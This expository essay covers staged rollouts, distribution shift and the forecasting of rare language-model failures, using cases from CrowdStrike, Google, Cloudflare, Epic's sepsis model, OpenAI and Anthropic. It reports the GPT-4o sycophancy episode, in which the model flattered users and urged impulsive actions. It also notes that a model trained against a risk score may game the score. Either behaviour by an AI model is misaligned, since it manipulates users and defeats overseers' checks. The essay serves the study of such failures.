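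CrowdStrike puts new versions of its program through long testing. Between versions, it sends out small files of patterns that the program uses to recognize suspicious activity, so that it can react quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch between the program and these files. In February 2024 the company had added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

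For months this didn't matter, because every pattern of the new type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look for the missing value. All 12 cases in the automated tests had a wildcard there, and so did the first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers. On July 19 the company sent out a pattern that had something other than a wildcard in the 21st field. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list and crashed. A separate checking program had approved the file, because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

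The 12 cases and the earlier live updates provided evidence about the other 20 fields but did not test the 21st, because they all used a wildcard there. A thousand more patterns with the same wildcard would also have passed.

A canary would very likely have caught this fault. A machine crashed the next time Windows passed the program a certain common type of message, so a test group would have dropped offline. That drop would have stood out, because the number of machines connected to CrowdStrike normally varies by only about 1 percent from week to week. But the company sent pattern files to customers without a staged rollout. Recovery was slow because a computer that crashed before downloading the corrected file couldn't use it. About 99 percent of machines were back online by July 29.

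CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added checks that stop the program from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with a non-wildcard criterion. It releases new patterns to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each step. Customers also have more control over when they receive the patterns.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

The code that failed in Google's cloud outage of June 12, 2025, had gone through a staged release. It was part of Service Control, a system that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, copied in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new kind of quota check on May 29 and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because the new check would run only after a certain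 change to the policy data, and nobody made that change during the rollout.

Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google copies quota policies around the world within seconds, because customers' quotas are global. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the new check for the first time and crashed. It then restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

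Google had prepared a switch for turning off this part of the system. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had used the switch everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and the region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. The usual protection is for each copy to wait a random time before trying again, and to wait longer after each failure, but Service Control didn't do this properly. A reliability engineer guessed in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that this would be hard to test, since the system rarely runs in the conditions that would reveal the problem. An ordinary canary wouldn't create those conditions, because it doesn't restart a whole region at once.

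Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. This seems right only if staging had also included a policy with blank fields, because the check might have passed another test that used only well-formed data.

The company promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to spread global data gradually enough to detect problems on the way. It also planned to make Service Control "fail open", letting requests through when a check breaks. That is sensible for quotas, where a broken check means some customers briefly use more than their share. An invoice agent should instead stop paying when its check of bank details breaks.

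### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. On November 18, 2025, visitors to many of them saw error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file that had grown too big.

The file listed the traits, called features, that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a program rebuilt the file from a database and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots. The file normally contained about 60 features. To save time, the software that read it set aside memory for at most 200.

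That morning, engineers gradually changed the permissions on the database, one part at a time. The change was reasonable, but it made additional tables visible to the program that built the list. The program's query didn't specify which tables to read, so it now returned duplicates, and the list grew past 200 entries. Cloudflare's newer traffic software failed when it read the longer list. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real people.

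The gradual change made the cause harder to find. Every five minutes, the query ran on either an updated part of the database, which gave the network a bad list, or an old part, which gave it a good one. Websites went down, recovered and went down again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time. The first errors appeared at about 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare didn't stop the bad lists until 14:24.

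In a canary, a team watches the part of the system it has changed. Here that was the database, which was working as intended. The damage was in a different system, and it reached the whole network as soon as the first updated part of the database produced a list. Google's engineers warn of a milder form of this problem, in which a bad canary also harms its control because the two share other systems. Comparing the two groups may then show little difference, so the engineers recommend also checking the service against fixed standards.

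Cloudflare's first remedies were to check its own generated files as strictly as files from customers, add more switches for turning features off everywhere, and review how its traffic software handles errors. The company already released software in stages, with automatic rollback, but its configuration system delivered changes to the whole network in seconds. After another outage from a configuration change, a new plan required these changes to go through similar stages, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare acknowledged that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary. In May 2026, it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete. The main new tool packages a configuration change so that engineers can release it gradually, watch its effects and roll it back automatically.

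CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare released program code carefully but sent data to everyone at once, and the data triggered the failures. They sent it this way because attackers and bots change quickly and quotas have to agree across regions. But a new data file can affect a program as much as new code can. A similar failure occurred in February 2026, when a configuration change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused nearly two hours of errors for business customers. Google Cloud (2026) found that the change caused trouble only with certain requests.

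### What canaries prevent, and what they depend on

A list of failures understates what canary releases achieve, because the bad releases they stop don't make the news. Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Davidovič and Beyer write that automatic canary analysis has probably prevented hundreds of outages at Google that would have required a formal investigation, and that teams that don't use it have noticeably more such outages.

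The most detailed recent figures come from CloudKitchens, where bad releases once triggered well over 75 percent of outages. Its canaries blocked more than 1,100 releases in the third quarter of 2025, according to Dauginis and Chen. After the company improved its method, it caught 82 percent more bad releases than in the previous quarter, though it ran only 28 percent more canary releases. Dauginis and Chen expect such checks to matter more as AI writes more of the code and people have less time to inspect it.

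None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Teams that adopt canary analysis may be more careful in other ways, and many of the 1,100 blocked releases might have done little harm. Google's team considered letting some releases that failed canary analysis proceed as a test, but expected the results to be too noisy to interpret. Instead, it looked at past outages that its system could have prevented with one more feature, and usually added that feature. Still, the evidence from the three companies is consistent, because many bad releases crash or return errors within minutes, and canaries are very good at finding those.

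The method depends on harm during the canary being small, visible and reversible. Most web services meet this condition without anyone thinking about it. Google calculates harm on the assumption that it is proportional to traffic, so 5 percent of the traffic means 5 percent of the harm. Its engineers note that this covers errors and downtime but not incidents such as a data leak. A canary that handles 1 percent of requests can expose an entire customer database in a single request.

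A release can also cause harm that doesn't show in the metrics. CloudKitchens had outages after engineers changed the format of shared data in a way that older software couldn't read. The canary could read the new format but the control, which ran the old version, couldn't, so the canary had fewer errors and looked healthier while it was causing the damage. If someone deletes part of a service by mistake, the canary has no figures for the missing part, so no comparison takes place. CloudKitchens now also follows orders from beginning to end across its most important services to check whether customers are getting what they asked for.

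The hardest part for automation that acts in the outside world is undoing what it has done. Knight could stop its router but had to take the loss on the shares it had already bought and sold. In a press release about the case, the SEC's Daniel Hawke said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

If the invoice agent pays a regular supplier twice, the company can probably deduct the extra amount from the next invoice. But money sent to a criminal's account may be gone within hours, and the company may not learn of it until the real supplier asks to be paid. A canary of 1,000 invoices limits the number of such payments, but one wrongly paid invoice for $2 million could cost more than all the other mistakes together.

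## Models that passed their tests and failed on live inputs, 2009 to 2025

Engineers eventually traced the outages at Knight, CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare to specific defects, such as an old function on one server or a file with too many entries. A machine-learning model can fail in live use without any such defect. It learns from examples how inputs relate to answers, and it may do well on its test cases but badly in production because the live cases are different.

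### How live inputs differ from test inputs

P(x, y) is how often input x occurs with right answer y in the test cases, and Q(x, y) is how often they occur together in live use. **Distribution shift** means that P and Q are different. A test measures average accuracy over P, so adding more test cases from P makes that estimate more precise but doesn't measure average accuracy over Q, which is what users experience.

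Each distribution has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often an input turns up, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given answer is the right one for that input. For the invoice company, a change in P(x) alone could mean that more suppliers send photographs instead of typed documents. If P(y | x) changes, the same input has a new right answer. An invoice that the agent should have paid in March may need a query in June because the supplier has changed banks and the account number on the invoice is out of date.

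A system can also change the inputs it receives. Suppose the agent pays invoices without an order number faster than the clerks did. Suppliers notice, and more of them stop including the number. A test on last year's invoices can't cover this, because suppliers only changed their habits once the agent was live. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. Once such a model is used for diagnosis, it receives images of lesions that no one has marked yet.

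A change in the mix of inputs alone can turn a very good score into a poor one. Suppose the invoice agent handles every typed invoice correctly but gets half of the photographed ones wrong. Only 6 of the team's 300 test invoices are photographs, compared with 30 percent of live invoices.

| | Typed | Photographed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 98% | 2% | 0.98 × 1.00 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 99% |
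| Live | 70% | 30% | 0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 85% |

The company expects 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 invoices and gets 15,000, although the agent is exactly as good at each type of invoice as it was in the test. Even if the company had known the live mix in advance, it could not have predicted live accuracy precisely, because the test included only six photographs. The agent made mistakes on three of them, which is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true accuracy on photographs of 12 to 88 percent. Overall live accuracy could therefore be from about 74 to 96 percent.

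The 1 percent canary would expose this problem quickly, because its 50 invoices a day come from the live mix and the agent would get about 7 or 8 of them wrong. But the canary samples only that month's mix, so its result would no longer apply if the company later took on a few hundred small suppliers who photograph all their invoices.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

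The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 percent. Only about one in eight patients who set off an alert had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

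Much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's seems to come from what each counted as a correct prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. He didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. In the notation above, P(y | x) in Epic's test differed from the one that mattered to the hospital.

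A hospital's mix of patients can change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts before and after each hospital system's first case of COVID-19. Three weeks before that case, 9 percent of patients set off an alert on a given day, and three weeks after it, 21 percent did. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients by then but received 43 percent more alerts. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct.

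Slower changes seem to do less damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found a fairly modest decline in performance when a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 was applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 admissions, the model missed about one more of the 11 patients with sepsis than it had in the earlier period, and wrongly flagged about 7 more of the 89 without it.

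Later studies of Epic's model mostly support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. The figure for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even a careful test at one hospital was a poor guide to how the model would perform at another. Among Epic's other models, one that predicts which patients will deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported, but one that predicts the need for end-of-life care had an average of 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. A hospital that had only Epic's figures couldn't have known which ones later studies would confirm.

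In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the new version's performance over 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and at three of the four it matched or exceeded Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model kept running silently, a form of shadow mode, and did worse at every site.

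The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 points out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Between 74 and 87 percent of the patients who set off alerts at those thresholds didn't have sepsis. These figures leave out the 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, in which patients developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. In August 2025, more than 100 health organizations were still using the original model.

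### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The dispute over the sepsis model was about its accuracy, but Google's eye-screening model had a problem that its accuracy figure did not measure. The model looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and nurses who sent eye photographs to a specialist could wait up to 10 weeks for a result. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model could in principle deliver a result in less than 10 minutes, with more than 90 percent accuracy.

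For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the model at 11 clinics. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph that wasn't good enough to grade. MIT Technology Review reported that the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each image, and staff at one clinic with a slow connection screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

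Suppose the model rejected 20 of every 100 photographs and was right about 90 percent of the rest. Then about 72 of every 100 led to a correct result. Rejecting a blurred photograph is arguably right, because a system shouldn't guess about an input unlike those it has learned from. The invoice agent should likewise pass an illegible invoice to a clerk. But if it passes on 20 percent of 100,000 invoices a month, the company still needs clerks to process 20,000.

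The model's diagnostic accuracy held up better than its fit with the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on patients in Thailand's national screening program. The model identified 91.4 percent of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8 percent for retina specialists, and both had a low rate of false alarms. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the system has since screened more than 200,000 patients, and one of its lessons is that training data should reflect the varied quality of real data.

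### Equal scores and different behavior

In both medical cases, someone who knew the clinic or the definition of sepsis could have predicted trouble. D'Amour and colleagues described a less predictable problem. Two models with the same design, training data and test score can still behave differently in use.

Training usually involves some randomness, and a number called the seed controls it. The researchers trained the same model several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, and confirmed that the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data. They then ran a set of stress tests on every copy. Some compared accuracy between groups of cases, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and others changed one feature of an input to see whether the answer changed when it shouldn't.

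Some copies did noticeably better than others on the stress tests. If the training data were simply misleading, they should all have failed in much the same way. The researchers found this variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, using production-quality models. They called the cause **underspecification**, meaning that many different models fit the training data and pass the test equally well, so the training process returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

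One copy of an invoice model might find the bank account number using the words "account number", while another uses its position in the bottom right corner. If the number is in that corner on all 300 test invoices, both copies get a perfect score, but the second will fail when a supplier moves the number. A team that retrains its model every month may replace the first copy with the second and see no change in the score. The first copy's months of clean live results are then weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

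Test scores are still quite informative. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes a nearly linear relationship that researchers have found, for many shifts in image data, between models' accuracy on ordinary test data and their accuracy on the shifted data. A team that knows this relationship can use a new model's ordinary test score to predict how it will do on the shifted data.

It is hard to know when such a forecast will work. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of predicting a model's performance on shifted data and found that they failed when groups of cases had strong spurious correlations. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a correlation as spurious when a feature's relation to the right answer changes between training and use, while other features keep theirs. The bottom right corner is such a feature.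 For images without strong spurious correlations, the predictions ranked performance roughly correctly, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The forecasts are therefore least reliable for a model that has learned a shortcut, which is the kind a team would most like to detect.

### Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI staged the release of an early language model, GPT-2, by the size of the model instead of the number of users. In February 2019 the company announced a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but published only one with 124 million. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The pauses between releases gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to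 look for misuse and to study how convincing people found the text.

These stages tested what the public would do with the model more than whether it worked. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was limited evidence about the full model, since a spammer with no use for the small version might have wanted the large one. OpenAI also could not have rolled back a release, because anyone who had downloaded a model could keep it.

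In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which it could do because ChatGPT runs on the company's own servers. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

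OpenAI first ran the update on test questions about subjects such as math and coding, checked it for safety and had experienced staff talk to it. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which works much like a canary, and compared ratings, preferences and usage. Results on the test questions were generally good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but nobody was specifically measuring sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

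The A/B test used real people with real questions, so distribution shift doesn't explain this failure very well. The problem was that the test measured how much users liked the update, and people often like being agreed with. A larger trial would only have measured this more precisely. Part of the training had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The trial then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn approval in the wrong way. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination.

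The full release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This shift in the mix of inputs made the same fault more harmful than it would have been before.

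Afterward the company added tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when an A/B test looks good. A comparable mistake with the invoice agent would be to judge the canary by supplier satisfaction, because an agent that immediately paid every invoice, including inflated ones, would score very well.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

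A model's answers can also get worse in production even though the model hasn't changed. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on August 5, when 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a much longer context window. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. These percentages understate the harm to some users, because a person whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again for later messages. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's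 programming tool, had at least one message go to a wrong server.

On August 25, Anthropic introduced the second fault, a wrong setting on servers with one type of chip. It occasionally made the model produce out-of-place text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

The third problem affected how the software chose each token. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. This fault appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same question could get a good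 answer one time and a bad one the next.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers check answers by hand, and releases changes to small canary groups first. It concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a healthy model gets 80 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and the first fault lowers this to 60 percent for the requests it affects. When it affects 0.8 percent of requests, the average score falls to

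0.992 × 80 + 0.008 × 60 = 79.84 percent

Chance typically moves such a score by more than a point from one run to the next, so nobody could detect a drop of 0.16. With 16 percent of requests affected, the score would have fallen to 76.8, which is probably detectable, but only by someone running the benchmark on the live servers at that hour.

Users noticed the problem first, but their reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different systems. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously in production. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation that is slightly slower.

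### Simulated customers and real ones

Teams that test an agent before release need someone for it to talk to. Real people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model play the customer. The test inputs then depend on how well that model imitates people.

A widely used test of this kind, τ-bench, covers customer service for an airline and a shop. A simulated customer asks the agent for help with a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. At the end, a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the same 165 tasks and the same agent but had 451 people play the customers, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

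The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent. A company that tested only with the model that gave the highest score would have expected 22 failures per 100 tasks instead of 36. The agent did worse than with people when four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation played the customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

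The simulators made the agent's work easier. A person might open by saying only that she needs help with a return, while a simulator tends to give a full name, email address and order number at once. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, and people in 15 percent. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often just tried something else.

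Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator behave more like people by giving it a new prompt based on their findings. In a test on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale, and its success rates moved further from the human ones. They regard this as a small first experiment.

The automatic scoring was also doubtful. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 percent of those marked as successes. Some of this disagreement may be because the program can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, and later audits found errors in the tasks themselves. A customer may also be satisfied with an outcome that breaks the company's rules, so neither human judgment nor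 the program's scoring is obviously the right measure.

Some simulators produced success rates close to those with people. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The rates for separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. A team that only wants a success rate may get a usable one from a well-chosen simulator, but it needs some results from people to choose the simulator.

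The error can go in either direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so a team can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a simulated test could miss a problem that mostly affects those customers.

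Even the people in Zhou's experiment played scripted roles with no money at stake, and they talked to only one agent. Real customers also have to work out what they want and describe it themselves. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on research in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95 percent accuracy in the lab. When volunteers used the chatbots for medical help, they got worse results than with a Google search because of how they asked their questions.

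Zhou and colleagues suggest still using simulators, which are fast and repeatable, for broad comparisons between agents. People would then carry out a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check that the ranking stays the same. A company with a product already in use can also get realistic inputs from the conversations it has recorded. Deployment simulation uses these conversations to estimate how often a new model will fail.

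## Forecasting live failures from small samples, 2025 and 2026

Recorded live conversations make a test more realistic, but the test can still be too small to contain a rare failure. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published separate methods for estimating how often a model will fail in live use. Anthropic's method extrapolates from a small test, even one with no failures, to a much larger number of uses. OpenAI's method has the new model answer a large sample of recent conversations and counts the failures.

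### The chance that one query fails

An ordinary test loses information by recording only whether the model passed or failed each case, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A query's **elicitation probability** is the chance that the model produces a particular bad behavior in response. If the invoice agent would pay a confusing invoice wrongly in 2 runs out of 1,000, that invoice has an elicitation probability of 0.002. The team would probably run it once, see a correct payment and record a pass.

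In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to learn more from a test with no failures. Two sets of test invoices can both produce no failures even if the invoice most likely to fail has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in the first set and a 1-in-50 chance in the second. The second result is much more worrying, but counting failures doesn't distinguish them.

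The highest probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 invoices each have a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong payment and one has a 20 percent chance. The expected number of wrong payments is about 0.201, and the one risky invoice contributes 99.5 percent of it. Processing more invoices raises the chance of encountering one at least this risky. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. But small probabilities can also add up. In their experiments, the chance of at least one harmful answer was sometimes high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

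### Extending a line from the ten worst queries

The method first measures the elicitation probability of every test query. The direct way is to run each query many times and count the failures. If the bad behavior is one exact sentence, researchers can instead calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, which takes much less compute.

Most of these probabilities are close to zero, so the next step converts each probability p to a score that spreads them out:

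score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability always gives a higher score. The method then takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. If S is the share of queries above a given score, the method fits a straight line through those ten points:

log S = a × score + b

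Finally, it extends the line to rarer queries. To forecast the worst query in 100,000, it finds the score at which S is 1 in 100,000 and converts that score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. In one, named after Emil Gumbel, log S is nearly a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues assumed this pattern and checked how well it fit their data.

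Suppose the company measures 1,000 invoices and the line passes through two points. One invoice in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of a wrong payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. If p is 10 to the power −k, k falls from 4 to 3, or by a quarter, when the number of invoices rises tenfold. Because the line is straight on the transformed scale, k falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold rise.

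| Number of invoices | k | Forecast chance of failure for the worst invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

Every invoice in the test had very little chance of failing, but the forecast for a month at full volume includes one with about a 2 percent chance.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

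Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. This suggests that the rest were typically off by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives the developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72 percent of the time.

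Counting only an exact sentence as harmful is a narrow test. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, though these forecasts went only as far as 10,000 queries. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

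All these results assume that the test queries and the live ones come from the same distribution. The researchers guaranteed this by dividing one pool of queries into a test part and a "live" part. They suggest that a developer could use past queries or a small beta, but acknowledge that usage changes and attackers adapt. The 1,000 invoices from the invoice company's canary would meet the condition until the mix of suppliers changed, but its 300 handmade invoices wouldn't. The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, and a service that answers billions of queries would have to extend it much further.

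### Kinds of input missing from the test

Even a random sample of live inputs can give a misleading forecast. Suppose 1 invoice in 5,000 comes with a forged notice that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent often accepts these notices as real. A random sample of 1,000 invoices has an 82 percent chance of containing none of them, but a month of 100,000 invoices contains about 20. If the sample has none, the ten highest scores in the test would come from ordinary invoices that are a little confusing, and extrapolating from those scores would give no information about forgeries.

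Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined this weakness mathematically, then tested the method on real prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven openly available models, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

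This result matters to anyone relying on the line, but those forecasts used only 44 test prompts. That is fewer than half as many as in the smallest test by Jones and colleagues, who found that larger tests gave better forecasts. In Schwarzer and Niekum's larger tests of a similar score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 and 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume the error will be on the safe side, or correct for it with a fixed margin.

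They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test part and a large deployment part, and adjusted the model so that its results on the test part would predict its worst results on the deployment part. They tried this on a simple agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15 percent of the grids had traps, so a test of 96 grids usually contained none, while a deployment of 1,920 almost always did. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve task performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method clearly did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts using past errors.

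Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt with language models and real prompts ruined the models, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They also caution that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Measuring elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of computation. If the invoice company ran each of 1,000 invoices 500 times, it would need 500,000 runs, five times its monthly workload, and each run of an agent takes many steps. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for single answers than they would have by running the original model. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version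 and corrected the count. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth.

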